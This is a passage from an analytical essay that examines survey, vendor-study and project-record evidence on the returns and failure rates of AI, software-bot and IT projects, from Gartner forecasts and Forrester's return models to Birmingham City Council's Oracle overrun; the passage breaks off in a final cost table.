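Energy companies had ended 34% of their projects, including 9% that they had put into use and later switched off, which pilot counts leave out.

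### Two forecasts from Gartner

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecast that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025, according to *Why AI Projects Fail*, an article from the Milwaukee School of Engineering. The S&P surveys suggest that this was about right or too low. By late 2024 the average company was already dropping 46% of its proofs of concept. The later figure of 26% is slightly below the forecast, but it leaves out older projects and will rise as companies decide about the unfinished ones. Neither survey separates generative AI from other kinds of AI, so neither can show whether the forecast was right. The forecast also gave only a minimum, so an abandonment rate of 60% would have confirmed it just as well.

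*AI Failure Pattern Library* records Gartner's other forecast, that companies will cancel more than 40% of projects that use AI agents by the end of 2027, a year from now. In a 2026 survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 49% of organizations had cut back agent rollouts when costs exceeded value, according to PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value*. Another 5% had not deployed agents, so just over half of those with agents had cut back. But narrowing or pausing a rollout is not the same as cancelling it, and KPMG interprets the cuts as better judgement about which agents are worth paying for.

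*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations was flat at 22%. Gartner could be right about cancellations even if agent use keeps growing.

### RAND's 80%

The RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, was repeating other people's numbers when it reported that 80% of AI projects fail, though the figure is often described as RAND's own finding. The sentence in its 2024 report on failed AI projects, which *AI Apocalypse* quotes, begins "By some estimates". ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly described the 80% as research that RAND had cited. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributed it to RAND's own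 research, as many others have done since. The comparison that usually accompanies the figure, that AI projects fail twice as often as IT projects without AI, has also been misquoted. MSOE's article describes the second group as IT projects "that do employ AI".

RAND's own research consisted of interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong. Interviews of this kind can identify causes but not how often projects fail. RAND drew five causes from them:

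- Managers misunderstand the problem that AI is supposed to solve, or fail to explain it to the engineers.
- The organization lacks the data to train a good model.
- The team cares more about using the newest technology than about solving the users' problem.
- The organization lacks the infrastructure to manage its data and put a finished model to work.
- The problem is too hard for AI.

Misaligned goals were the leading cause of failure, though engineers may be inclined to blame managers, and a survey of managers might have produced a different list. Still, EY also attributed the failures of software bots mostly to management. Shortages of training data matter less now that most companies rent a finished model, but companies still have trouble accessing their own data. In S&P's energy survey, 54% of the organizations with data access problems said these had materially affected an AI project's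 schedule, scope or performance, and another 15% said the problems had halted a project or led to its failure.

### Surveys of returns in 2026

Survey results on returns range from very discouraging to very encouraging. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, noted that ten weeks after the NANDA story, a Wharton report found that 75% of companies were already seeing a positive return on generative AI. Wharton (2025) produced the report with GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy.

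The 2026 surveys disagree nearly as much. Gartner conducted one, which TechInformed has covered. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, governance and security, conducted another. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells business data, reported a third in a press release, *As Adoption Surges, Data Readiness Emerges as the Critical Bottleneck* (2026). The table lists them with those of S&P, McKinsey and KPMG.

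| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet | Businesses worldwide, early 2026 | Has AI brought any measurable return? | 60% yes, including 24% with broad or strong returns |
| S&P, in De Lima and colleagues | 1,007 people at organizations that had invested in AI | How many of the past year's AI projects are on track for a positive return within 12 months? | 46% of projects |
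| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, May–June 2026 | Has AI added anything to the organization's operating profit? | 37% yes |
| KPMG, in PPC Land | Organizations, 95% of them with agents | Have the costs and value of agents stayed in line? | 24% yes; 49% had cut back |
| Gartner, in TechInformed | 1,303 people at organizations with revenue of at least $50 million | Has the organization scaled AI across several business units, or become "AI-first"? | 22% yes |
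| ISACA | More than 3,400 IT audit, governance and security professionals | Has AI met or exceeded expectations of return? | 22% yes |

The two 22% results measure different things. Gartner's measures how widely organizations use AI, and an organization that has scaled it across every department could still be losing money on it. About 11% of organizations in Gartner's survey lacked a clear view of what their departments spent on AI, so they would have trouble calculating a return. ISACA's result depends on what people had expected. A 20% return would please a company that hoped to break even but disappoint one that was promised 100%.

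Dun & Bradstreet asked about any return on a project and got 60%, while McKinsey asked about any effect on the whole organization's profit and got 37%. A return on one project is easier to achieve than a visible effect on total profit, which may explain the gap. A billion-dollar company that saves $300,000 a year on invoices has a measurable return but no noticeable change in profit. Some McKinsey respondents who saw no effect on company profit still reported savings in particular departments, and about four in ten respondents whose organizations used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there.

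McKinsey also identifies "high performers", respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describe its value as significant. They make up 92, or 6%, of the 1,521 respondents whose organizations use AI. Neither this share nor the proportion reporting any effect on profit has changed since 2025, although the proportion of AI-using organizations that were scaling it rose from 38% to 44%. According to *AI Failure Pattern Library*, a 2025 Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,250 people found that 5% of companies were creating substantial value at scale. NANDA's 5% is close to both figures, though NANDA wrongly treated the other 95% as having gained nothing. The definitions differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but about one organization in 20 has probably had a large gain from AI.

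About 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, more than twice the share that reported any effect on profit. Either little of the saved time turns into money or people overestimate how much time they save, and a survey can't show which.

McKinsey, which sells advice on transforming companies with AI, reports that nearly three-quarters of high performers have fundamentally redesigned their work processes, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Redesign may well help, but companies that already make money from AI also have more reason to reorganize around it, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells products meant to improve companies' data, emphasizes that only 5% of organizations consider their data adequately ready for AI. If the 5% and the 60% with a measurable return are shares of the same organizations,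 then at least 55% of them got that return with data they didn't consider adequately ready.

### Executives recruited by central banks

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They drew respondents from existing business panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University.

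On average, 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but 89% of executives said it had had no effect on their firm's labour productivity (sales per employee) over the past three years. More than 90% saw no effect on employment. Respondents chose from five categories, from a large negative effect to a large positive one, with a small effect (under 5%) counted as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. It would have been almost the same, about 0.28% (0.11 × 2.5%), if the 11% who reported an effect had all reported a small gain.

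As with NANDA, the denominator matters, because the 89% includes firms that don't use AI and so could hardly have gained from it. If all the executives who reported an effect work at firms that use AI, then 11 out of 69, or 16%, of those firms saw an effect. At the other 84%, executives saw none.

The same executives expect much more from the next three years. Some 25% forecast a small gain in productivity and 12% a large one, while 60% forecast none. With the remaining 3% as small losses, the calculation is:

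(0.25 × 2.5) + (0.12 × 7.5) − (0.03 × 2.5) = 1.45%

The executives expect an average gain of 1.4% in sales per employee, nearly five times the gain of the past three years. More than half of that average comes from the 12% who expect a gain of "more than 5%", which the researchers counted as 7.5%. Had they counted it as 10%, the average would have been about 1.75%. The executives also expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7%, so about half of the expected rise in sales per employee comes from having fewer employees. Americans expected the largest gain, at 2.3%, followed by the British at 1.9% and the Germans and Australians at 0.9%.

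### Why recruitment changes the answer

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents saw some effect on profit, while in the executive panels 11% saw some effect on productivity. Part of the gap comes from the different questions, because a firm can raise its profit by spending less on outside agencies without changing its sales per employee. The respondents were also very different.

Surveys about AI tend to attract people who are interested in it. S&P questioned only organizations that had invested in AI, and NANDA approached leaders at industry conferences. The American, British and German business panels track sales, prices and jobs, and they started before ChatGPT did. An executive who joined the British panel in 2016 to help the Bank of England follow the economy stays on it whether or not the firm uses AI. The researchers added their AI questions to the regular ones, so the panels also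 cover firms with nothing to report about AI.

Paid online surveys of people who are hard to find, such as chief executives, can also attract impostors who want the fee. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found impostor rates as high as 80%. The operators of the American and British panels guard against this by recruiting executives by telephone, confirming their position and company, and paying them nothing. Even a much lower impostor rate could distort a result. If 10% of real executives have seen a gain from AI, and a fifth of respondents are impostors, 60% of whom claim a gain, the survey would show 20%, twice the true figure. There is no evidence that this happened in the McKinsey or Gartner surveys, but few published AI surveys describe their checks as fully as Yotzov and colleagues do.

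The samples also differ in company size. Of the McKinsey respondents whose organization's revenue is known, 37% worked at organizations with revenue of at least $1 billion a year. Such companies are a tiny minority of all firms, and the panels are designed to represent firms of every size. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. McKinsey's sample may therefore be a better guide to big companies, which account for most spending on enterprise software, while the panels may be a better guide to firms in general.

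The panels also have weaknesses. An executive can easily tick "no effect" when the true effect is half a percent, because few companies could detect a change that small among everything else that affects sales. The answers therefore rule out large gains at most firms but not small ones. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and some may not know what their staff do with it. The executives also answered by January 2026, about four months before McKinsey's respondents, though McKinsey found no rise in the share reporting an effect on profit.

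Yotzov and colleagues trust the forecasts partly because the executives have been good at predicting their own sales and employment a year ahead. However, firms have decades of experience with sales and very little with generative AI. British executives raised their three-year forecast of AI's effect on productivity from 1.5% to 1.9% within a year, while nearly nine in ten still saw no effect. Among McKinsey's respondents, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce in the year to mid-2026, but only 14% reported that it had.

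## Vendor-commissioned return studies and customer success stories

Most executives on the central banks' panels saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity, and those who did could only call it small or large. Vendors, by contrast, give buyers precise percentages. Many of these come from a method called Total Economic Impact (TEI), in which a vendor pays Forrester's consulting arm to estimate a hypothetical company's three-year return on one product. UiPath's *Forrester* web page advertises a return of 97% for the company's software bots. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft Power Automate* gives 248% for a Microsoft tool that automates routine tasks, based on interviews with seven people at six companies. The figure was 116% in the Copilot study described earlier and 330% in a study of Blue Prism, another RPA vendor.

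### How Forrester builds the percentage

Blue Prism paid for *The Total Economic Impact Of SS&C Blue Prism Intelligent Automation Platform*, a Forrester study by Sythoff and Beaud (2024), and supplied the names of the customers to interview. Sythoff and Beaud interviewed five people, three of whom ran their organization's automation programme and so were describing their own work. They also surveyed 166 managers. They describe these managers in one place as working at organizations that use Blue Prism, but elsewhere only as responsible for RPA or similar software, so some may have been customers of other vendors. Blue Prism could comment on the draft, but Forrester kept editorial control.

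Forrester had more evidence for its Copilot study. It interviewed 16 people at 12 organizations that Microsoft had named and surveyed 367 people with experience of Copilot. Nine of the 12 organizations had at least 50,000 employees, compared with 4% of the organizations in the survey.

Forrester then merges the answers into a "composite organization", an invented company meant to resemble the customers. Blue Prism's composite is a financial firm with 10,000 employees and 500,000 customers who each spend $8,000 a year. By the third year, its bots run 120 processes. Forrester labels the source of each number in the calculation. Some numbers come from the interviews or the survey. Others are labeled "TEI standard", though these values can differ between studies, or "composite", which means Forrester chose them when it designed the company.

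In the third year, Blue Prism's composite organization saves 496,864 hours of staff time. Forrester values them at $36 each, counts half as productive, and deducts 10% for risk, which leaves $8.1 million. Copilot users save nine hours a month, valued at $38 an hour. With half of those hours counted, the saving is about $2,050 a year per user before the risk discount. The nine hours are a perceived gain, since they come from interviews and the survey.

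Extra sales matter even more to Blue Prism's result. Sythoff and Beaud assume that existing customers spend 3% more in the first year, 4% in the second and 5% in the third, because automation gives them better service. The third-year increase is worth $200 million in revenue and, at a 10% profit margin, $20 million in profit. Over three years, the assumption adds $30.4 million in benefits, nearly twice the cost of the whole project. It is labeled "composite", and the survey supports it only indirectly, since 76% of respondents *expected* automation to help their business grow in the next two years. One interviewee's company had grown 20% a year since buying the software, but nobody compared it with similar companies that hadn't bought it. Without the rise in customer spending, the 330% return falls to about 140%.

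In the Copilot model, the estimated sales gains are smaller and based on the interviews and survey. By the third year, salespeople find 2.7% more potential deals, win 2.5% more of them and keep 1% more of their customers. Together, these gains add $159 million to annual revenue, which yields $12.4 million of profit at a 7.8% margin.

| Three-year totals at present value | Blue Prism | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
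| Costs | $16.2 million | $17.1 million |
| Staff time saved | $12.7 million | $18.8 million |
| Profit from growth in sales | $50.3 million | $14.8 million |
| Other benefits | $6.7 million | $3.2 million |
| Advertised return | 330% | 116% |
| Return without the sales growth | 19% | 29% |

On saved time alone, Blue Prism's composite loses 22% of its investment. The 29% for Copilot is a little unfair to Microsoft, because Forrester credits a third of the users, those in sales, marketing and customer service, with extra sales instead of saved time. If their saved time is valued like everyone else's, the return without any sales growth is 83%. If users save four and a half hours a month instead of nine, that return drops to about 1%.

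Forrester's last step is a risk discount, which cuts each Copilot benefit by 10% or 15% and raises each cost by 5% or 10% to allow for organizations whose experience differs from the composite's. Without these adjustments, the return would be 162%, which is 46 percentage points higher. The discount is a real precaution, but its size has little to do with how the vendor chose the customers.

### Ten customers and three interviews

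Suppose a vendor has ten customers that each spent the same amount on its product. Their returns are −60%, −40%, −20%, 0%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 100% and 250%. The mean is 30%, but the median is 5%, so a typical customer barely earned its money back. The three best customers agree to be interviewed, and their average return is 130%.

The published return is more than four times the true mean, even though nobody has lied and an interviewer could report all three accounts perfectly. A 15% risk discount doesn't fix this. The three customers got back an average of $2.30 for each dollar they spent, and the discount lowers that to $1.96, a return of 96%. The discount would have to be about 43% to reach the true mean.

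It is unclear how much Blue Prism's five interviewees differed from its other customers. A survey reduces the risk of unrepresentative respondents because the vendor doesn't pick who answers. But respondents to the Copilot survey needed experience with the product at their organizations, and organizations that had tried it and stopped using it were probably under-represented.

Customer success stories have the same problem, and they don't use a composite, survey or risk discount. Microsoft's *IDC's 2024 AI opportunity study* (2024) mentions more than 200 of the company's top customer stories. In one, the telecommunications company Lumen estimates that Copilot saves its sellers an average of four hours a week, worth $50 million a year. At $50 an hour and 48 working weeks a year, that would take about 5,200 sellers, with every freed hour counted at full value. Forrester's usual practice would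 halve this to $25 million. Microsoft doesn't give Lumen's costs, so the return can't be calculated.

### The early case studies of software bots

A well-known early return figure for RPA comes from a real company, the British mobile phone operator Telefónica O2, which used more than 160 Blue Prism bots. The bots handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, such as moving a customer's number to a new SIM card. In *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015) reported that the bots paid for themselves in 12 months and returned between 650% and 800% over three years.

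Willcocks, Lacity and Craig worked with the London School of Economics, and Blue Prism was the launch sponsor of their research. The same sponsored project went on to produce *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging*, about an outsourcing company, and *Robotic Process Automation*, about an anonymous European utility. The researchers wanted to educate potential buyers through objective research, but they also wrote that they opened the O2 paper with the results "to convince potential RPA adopters". Most of the O2 account comes from Wayne Butterfield, the manager who had brought in the bots.

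Lacity and colleagues don't show how they or O2 calculated the return. *RPA Yields 3-Year ROI of 800%*, published by SSON, a trade site for managers of shared services, puts O2's net benefit over three years at £950,000. If the 650% to 800% return is based on that figure, the whole programme cost between £119,000 and £146,000, which seems very little for 160 bots. The calculation may have left out staff wages, because O2 moved people from one team to another to build the bots, with "zero effect" on the department's budget. If two of them cost £40,000 each a year, counting their wages for three years would add £240,000 to the costs and lower the return to between 184% and 198%, which would still be excellent.

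The £950,000 may be a projection rather than a measured gain. Before the rollout, O2's business case projected a net benefit of nearly £1 million over three years, which could be the same figure. Butterfield also spoke of savings of "two, three, or four million", so the true benefit may have been larger.

The number of jobs saved also depends on an estimate of how many people the work would otherwise have needed. O2's outsourcing provider in India had 375 people on this work in 2009 and about 250 in early 2015, a fall of 125. Lacity and colleagues put the saving in the hundreds because they estimated that, with O2's growth, the provider would otherwise have needed close to 500. Before it bought any bots, O2 had already cut the labour needed by 10% by scrapping and simplifying some processes.

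A buyer could learn more from the paper's account of what went wrong than from the 800% return. The bots at first ran two to three times slower than people, and O2 needed about 16 weeks to fix the computers that ran them. When eager customers ordered the same iPhone several times, the bots shipped them several phones.

Few companies got as far as O2. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* surveyed 424 people in September 2017 and found that only 3% of organizations, or about 13, had scaled up to 50 or more bots. A year later, Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* put the share at 4%. O2's return is therefore a poor guide to what other buyers got. The 3% measures scale, not success, because a company can run ten bots at a profit, so it doesn't confirm EY's claim that 30 to 50% of first projects fail.

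Deloitte, which advises companies on RPA, published an enthusiastic report that includes some less favorable results. Companies piloting bots expected to earn their money back in 9.3 months, while those that had put bots into regular use took 11.5 months, which is 24% longer but still under a year. Among organizations that had implemented bots, 63% said the work took longer than expected, and about six in ten said the bots had met or beaten their expectations of lower costs. Only 32 people answered these questions about expectations, but Deloitte's summary page presents such results as evidence that RPA "continues to meet and exceed expectations" without mentioning the small sample.

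### A return for every dollar

Microsoft pays the market research firm IDC to survey organizations about their return on generative AI, which IDC expresses as a multiple of the amount spent. The first survey, described in Microsoft's *New study validates the business value and opportunity of AI* (2023), questioned the AI decision maker at each of 2,109 organizations. In 2024, Microsoft reported an average return of $3.70 for every dollar invested in generative AI, and $10.30 for the leading companies. Lange and Schubmehl (2025), in *What every company can learn from Frontier firms leading the AI revolution*, put the average at 2.8 times the amount spent.

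The 2.8 is an average of rough estimates. Among 2,688 respondents whose organizations used generative AI, 11% reported a return of one times their spending, 30% two times, 32% three times, 14% four times and 8% five times. Another 2% reported more than five times, and 2% no return. Counting "more than five" as six, the average is:

(11 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 32 × 3 + 14 × 4 + 8 × 5 + 2 × 6) / 99 = 2.8

The divisor is 99 because the rounded percentages add up to 99. Respondents had to make or be accountable for decisions about generative AI, so they were evaluating their own decisions, and Lange and Schubmehl don't report any check of the answers against accounts. The categories have no place for a partial loss, so an organization that recovered half of what it spent would have to count as either a one-times return or none.

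The meaning of "2.8 times" is also unclear. It could mean that companies got back $2.80 for each dollar spent, which is a 180% return by the usual formula, or that they gained $2.80 on top of the dollar, which is a 280% return. Respondents may have read the question differently. The finding that 2% of users had no return is also hard to reconcile with Dun & Bradstreet's survey, in which 40% of businesses didn't report a measurable return.

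Lange and Schubmehl offer several reasons why the average fell from 3.7 to 2.8, including that the 2024 survey focused on traditional AI, which needs less initial investment. But Microsoft had published the 3.7 figure as the return on generative AI, and Lange and Schubmehl's own chart labels it the same way. If their explanation is right, this widely advertised figure partly reflects returns on traditional AI.

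Lange and Schubmehl also divide organizations into "Frontier firms", with a return of 2.84, and "laggards", with 0.84, and warn that laggards risk falling behind. The comparison is weak for two reasons. They sorted organizations partly by whether they were already making money from generative AI, so a better result was part of the definition of a Frontier firm. And 98% of Frontier firms used generative AI, compared with 31% of laggards. If they counted non-users as having a return of zero, the average return among users was 2.7 for laggards (0.84 / 0.31) and 2.9 for Frontier firms (2.84 / 0.98).

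They don't say whether they counted this way, but the other figures suggest they did. If 0.84 were the average for laggards that used generative AI, the middle group would need an average of about 3.5 to bring the overall figure up to 2.8, which would put it ahead of the Frontier firms. It is more likely that nearly all of the gap comes from differences in adoption, and that firms using the technology reported similar returns.

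IDC has done similar work for RPA. In 2021, UiPath announced a forecast it had commissioned from IDC, which projected that yearly benefits to UiPath customers would grow from $7 billion that year to $55 billion in 2025. According to IDC's *The Economic Impact of UiPath RPA* (2021), the forecast drew on a survey of 518 enterprises, 205 of them UiPath customers, and included both higher revenue and lower expenses. Because revenue is not profit, Forrester counts only 8 to 10 cents of each extra dollar of sales as a benefit. If IDC counted the whole dollar, its total greatly overstates the gain.

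### What buyers can use

Forrester's studies are easier to defend than the other two kinds because readers can examine how they reach their results. Forrester publishes its assumptions and strongly advises buyers to put their own estimates into the model. It also includes costs that a buyer might forget. A manager who counted only the licences for Copilot would calculate a return of 540% from the same benefits. With Blue Prism, customers spend more than six dollars on other costs for each dollar of subscription fees, mostly on the specialists who build and maintain the bots and on retraining staff.

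Some modelling choices in these studies are cautious. Forrester values an hour saved with Copilot at half the employee's pay, but an hour spent learning it at full pay. In the Blue Prism model, annual customer retention rises from 80% to 85.6%. Applied to all 250,000 customers, that increase would keep 14,000 who would otherwise have left, but Sythoff and Beaud apply it only to the 50,000 who normally leave and count 2,800.

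A vendor-funded study can therefore give a buyer a good list of costs and show what some customers say they have achieved. It can't establish the average customer's return, because the vendor helped choose the customers, or show that the product caused the gains, because there is no comparison group. Forrester tells readers not to expect the same return, but vendors and news sites often omit its cautions when they repeat the number. TimesLIVE (2024) ran a Microsoft-sponsored article whose headline said Copilot "drove" returns of up to 353% for small businesses, although this was the highest of three projections. SSON reported only the top of O2's 650% to 800% range.

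In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, reviewed claims on Microsoft's website and listed five that Microsoft had discontinued. One was a projected three-year return of 112% to 457%, which probably came from Forrester (2024), an earlier study with low, medium and high scenarios. Another was that Copilot users complete everyday tasks 29% faster. The watchdog did not calculate a return of its own, so there is no independent figure to compare with Forrester's, and dropping a claim doesn't prove it false. However, Forrester's later estimate of 116% is near the bottom of the advertised range.

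The US watchdog run by BBB National Programs reviewed Microsoft's claim that 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive after more than ten weeks. According to the organization's *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025), the study behind the claim showed only "a perception of productivity". The watchdog recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or make its basis clear. British government departments have also evaluated Copilot, but they were deploying it themselves.

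## Project budgets, public audits and individual failures

Vendor-funded return studies depend on what customers remember and are willing to report. Project records are firmer evidence about costs because they show both the approved budget and the actual cost. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, who study large projects at the University of Oxford, have collected such records for thousands of IT projects.

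Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 projects with an average cost of $167 million, including ERP and customer management systems. On average, the projects cost 27% more than budgeted. But one in six was a "black swan", their term for a rare and extreme event, and these projects overran their budgets by 200% and their schedules by almost 70% on average. The black swans add about 33 percentage points to the overall average cost overrun, so the other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

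*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) used a larger set of 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. For 4,677 of them, the data include both the cost estimated in the final business case and the actual cost. The actual cost excludes running and maintaining the system afterwards.

| Actual cost as a share of the estimate | All IT projects | ERP projects |
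|---|---|---|
| Median | 100% | 90% |
| Mean | 180% | 130% |
| Highest | 280 times | 80 times |
| Number of projects | 4,677 | 1,612 |

The highest ratio of cost to budget comes from a small workflow customization that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, so a very high ratio doesn't always mean a very large sum of money.

The ERP median looks much better than the results of Panorama's surveys, in which 58% of projects from 2010 to 2014 went over budget. Panorama's sample probably leans towards troubled projects, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues used only organizations that formally tracked their costs, and such organizations may also manage projects better.

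### A typical project and an average one

One very expensive project can pull the mean cost far above the median. Suppose a company runs ten projects with a budget of $1 million each, and they cost $0.8 million, $0.9 million, $0.9 million, $1 million, $1 million, $1 million, $1.1 million, $1.2 million, $1.6 million and $8.5 million. The median project is exactly on budget, but the total is $18 million, so the mean is $1.8 million, or 80% over budget. Without the last project, the mean would be $1.06 million.

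If each business case promised $2 million of benefits, a 100% return, and every project delivers its benefits in full, the median project returns the promised 100%. The ten projects together cost $18 million and produce $20 million of benefits, a return of 11%.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that 495 projects, or 10.6% of the 4,677, cost more than twice their estimate. (They give the share as 26.5%, which may refer only to projects that overran.) The costs of these projects roughly follow a power law, which means that the number of projects above a threshold shrinks by the same proportion each time the threshold doubles. With their fitted values, the share of all projects that cost more than *x* times the estimate, for any *x* above 2, is:

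share = 10.6% × (*x* / 2)^−1.3

Each doubling of *x* cuts the share by about 60%. Extreme cases become rare much faster under a bell curve. The table compares the two for 1,000 projects, using a bell curve centred on the budget with the same number of projects above twice the estimate.

| Projects per 1,000 that cost more than | Power law | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the estimate | 106 | 106 |
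| 4 times | 43 | 0.1 |
| 8 times | 17 | 0 |
| 16 times | 7 | 0 |

Under a bell curve, about one project in 11,000 would cost more than four times its estimate, compared with one in 23 under the power law. In the records, costs above ten times the estimate were even more common than the power law predicts.

Small samples usually miss the worst cases. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the expected worst overrun grows with the number of projects raised to the power of 0.77, so a sample ten times larger should contain a worst overrun nearly six times as large. This could partly explain why the average overrun was 27% in the first study and 80% in the second, though the two samples also contained different kinds of projects.

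The statistical case for the power law is good but not conclusive. The researchers found no significant difference between the data and a power law, and a direct comparison favoured the power law over the lognormal, another distribution with a long tail. The count of 495 projects that more than doubled their budgets does not depend on the exact formula.

### Where the records came from

Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. Some of the 29 were software suppliers and consultancies that shared their clients' records, so the firms' data cover 2,739 projects at 872 organizations. The other 2,653 projects belonged to 104 US government agencies. The researchers used freedom of information requests to obtain the budget forms that agencies must file with the White House budget office. The 2011 sample had an even larger share of public projects, with 92% at public agencies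 and 83% in the United States.

The later study leaves out cancelled projects because organizations seldom keep final figures for them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including these projects, and the firms that refused to take part, would make the results worse. This is plausible for the firms but less clear for cancelled projects, because a company that stops a $10 million project after spending $4 million is 60% under budget even though the project delivered nothing.

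Project cost records also leave out damage to the rest of the business. In 2003 the clothing company Levi Strauss decided to move to a single SAP system, with a proposed budget of less than $5 million. During the switch it couldn't fill orders and closed its three US distribution centres for a week. In the second quarter of 2008 it took a $192.5 million charge against earnings. Flyvbjerg and Budzier count this as a classic black swan, but most of that loss would not be recorded as project spending.

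The biggest omission from these datasets is benefits. Flyvbjerg and Budzier wrote that they compared estimated benefits with results, but they published no benefit figures. They advised companies to check whether they could survive if their largest project went 400% over budget and delivered only 25% to 50% of its benefits. For the later study, the researchers asked for estimated and actual benefits but analysed only cost, schedule and effort, explaining that judging a finished system involves the opinions of people with a stake in it. These datasets can therefore show how often the cost side of a business case was wrong, but not what return a project realized.

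### Why the estimates miss

Optimism bias is the tendency of planners to expect lower costs and higher benefits than the evidence supports. Planners may believe their estimates, or they may deliberately understate costs to win approval, which researchers call strategic misrepresentation. *Double Whammy* (2013), a paper on the risks of IT projects, calls the two causes delusion and deception. It adds a third, "Black Swan blindness", in which decision-makers underestimate risk because they tend to ignore rare, extreme outcomes.

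Cost records can't show whether a low estimate came from delusion or deception, because both produce the same figure. If most planners routinely set their budgets too low, the median project would overrun, but in the 2022 data it finished on budget. Planners' failure to allow for extreme cases therefore seems to explain more of the average overrun than everyday optimism does. However, the estimates came from final business cases, which followed internal negotiations, so the data would omit any lower figure that managers had used earlier to win support.

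Flyvbjerg and colleagues think extreme cost overruns come from connections between the parts of a system, because a fault in one part can force changes in others. They tested this by simulating a project of 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no connections, but one was linked to 75 others and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component overran by up to 280 units, and every component linked to it overran by the same amount. The total costs followed a power law.

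This is weak support, because the researchers built extreme overruns and highly connected components into the model. The model's power law also began at about 29 times the planned cost, compared with twice the estimate in the real data. ERP projects had the lowest average overrun of the project types in the study, at 30%, compared with 120% for supply chain systems. An ERP system should be a clear example of the problem, because its parts all depend on the same data.

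By contrast, *Overspend?* (2013), a paper on public-sector IT projects, found that standard software, the kind that ERP buyers purchase, had the highest risk of an extreme overrun, at 26%. The difference may come from its focus on public bodies or from how it defined an extreme case. It also found that every extra year of a project raised the average cost risk by 4.2 percentage points.

### Forecasting from similar projects

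Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate using the record of similar projects elsewhere. Planners choose a group of comparable finished projects, the reference class, and list how far each one's cost departed from its estimate. They use these differences to adjust their own estimate according to how much risk they will accept. Flyvbjerg and Budzier trace the method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They reported in 2011 that it had become mandatory for big public projects in the UK and Denmark.

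The ten projects above can serve as a reference class. Eight of them cost no more than 1.2 times their budgets, so a planner who estimates a new project at $1 million and accepts a 20% risk of an overrun would ask for $1.2 million. A planner who accepts only a 10% risk would ask for $1.6 million. The planner doesn't need to know why the earlier projects overran, and confidence in the new project doesn't change the figure.

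When a budget is adjusted by the average overrun of similar projects, the size of the adjustment depends on which projects someone counts as similar. In the 2022 data, the average for ERP projects would add 30% to a budget, while the average for all IT projects would add 80%. A manager can also avoid the adjustment by insisting that the project is unique, and *Overspend?* warns organizations to beware when people often make that claim.

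The record may also be incomplete. A reference class drawn from the 2022 data would exclude cancelled projects and any from the 338 firms that declined to take part. For new technologies such as AI agents, there may be hardly any finished projects to use.

Even a good reference class accounts poorly for extreme overruns. If the company above gave its ten projects $1.6 million each, it would set aside $16 million and still be $2 million short. Larger budgets may also change behaviour. Managers who know that a reviewer will add 30% can submit a lower first estimate, and a team with extra money may spend it. Eveleens and Verhoef showed with the Standish figures that padding budgets can raise the share of projects that finish within budget without improving anyone's ability to estimate.

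### Birmingham's finance system

In 2018, Birmingham City Council announced that it would replace its old SAP system. It chose Oracle Fusion, an ERP package that Oracle hosts, and planned to go live by February 2021 for £19 million, with only £1 million for contingencies, according to the technology news site The Stack. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) gives the budget in the 2019 business case as £19.965 million and the expected savings as £27 million. If those savings were the whole benefit, the promised return was 35%.

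The council's rule was "adopt, not adapt", meaning it would use the software as built and change its own procedures to fit, but it then customized the software. Insight Direct and the installation firm Evosys did the work under a contract worth about £12.3 million. One customization was a tool to match the council's books against its bank statements.

The system went live in April 2022, 14 months late, although a "red" rating had alerted officials to the risk of unpaid bills, uncollected debts and unreliable accounts. The council had frozen the design only two weeks earlier. Its steering committee approved the launch without assessing the financial impact or the test results, and the suppliers approved it too. Mark Stocks of Grant Thornton, the council's external auditor, later told councillors that nobody had tested the main ledger, accounts payable, accounts receivable or bank reconciliation.

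Birmingham City Council's bank-matching tool didn't work, and the council couldn't produce auditable accounts. According to Novaknown, the system misallocated about £2 billion of transactions, and logging of who had changed what was switched off for more than 18 months, which made fraud harder to detect. Staff corrected entries by hand, at a cost of £5.3 million. In June 2023 the council's cabinet believed that another £46 million would fix the urgent problems, according to *Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m*. The council later decided to reinstall the system from the beginning.

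| When | Cost figure |
|---|---|
| 2019 business case | £20 million |
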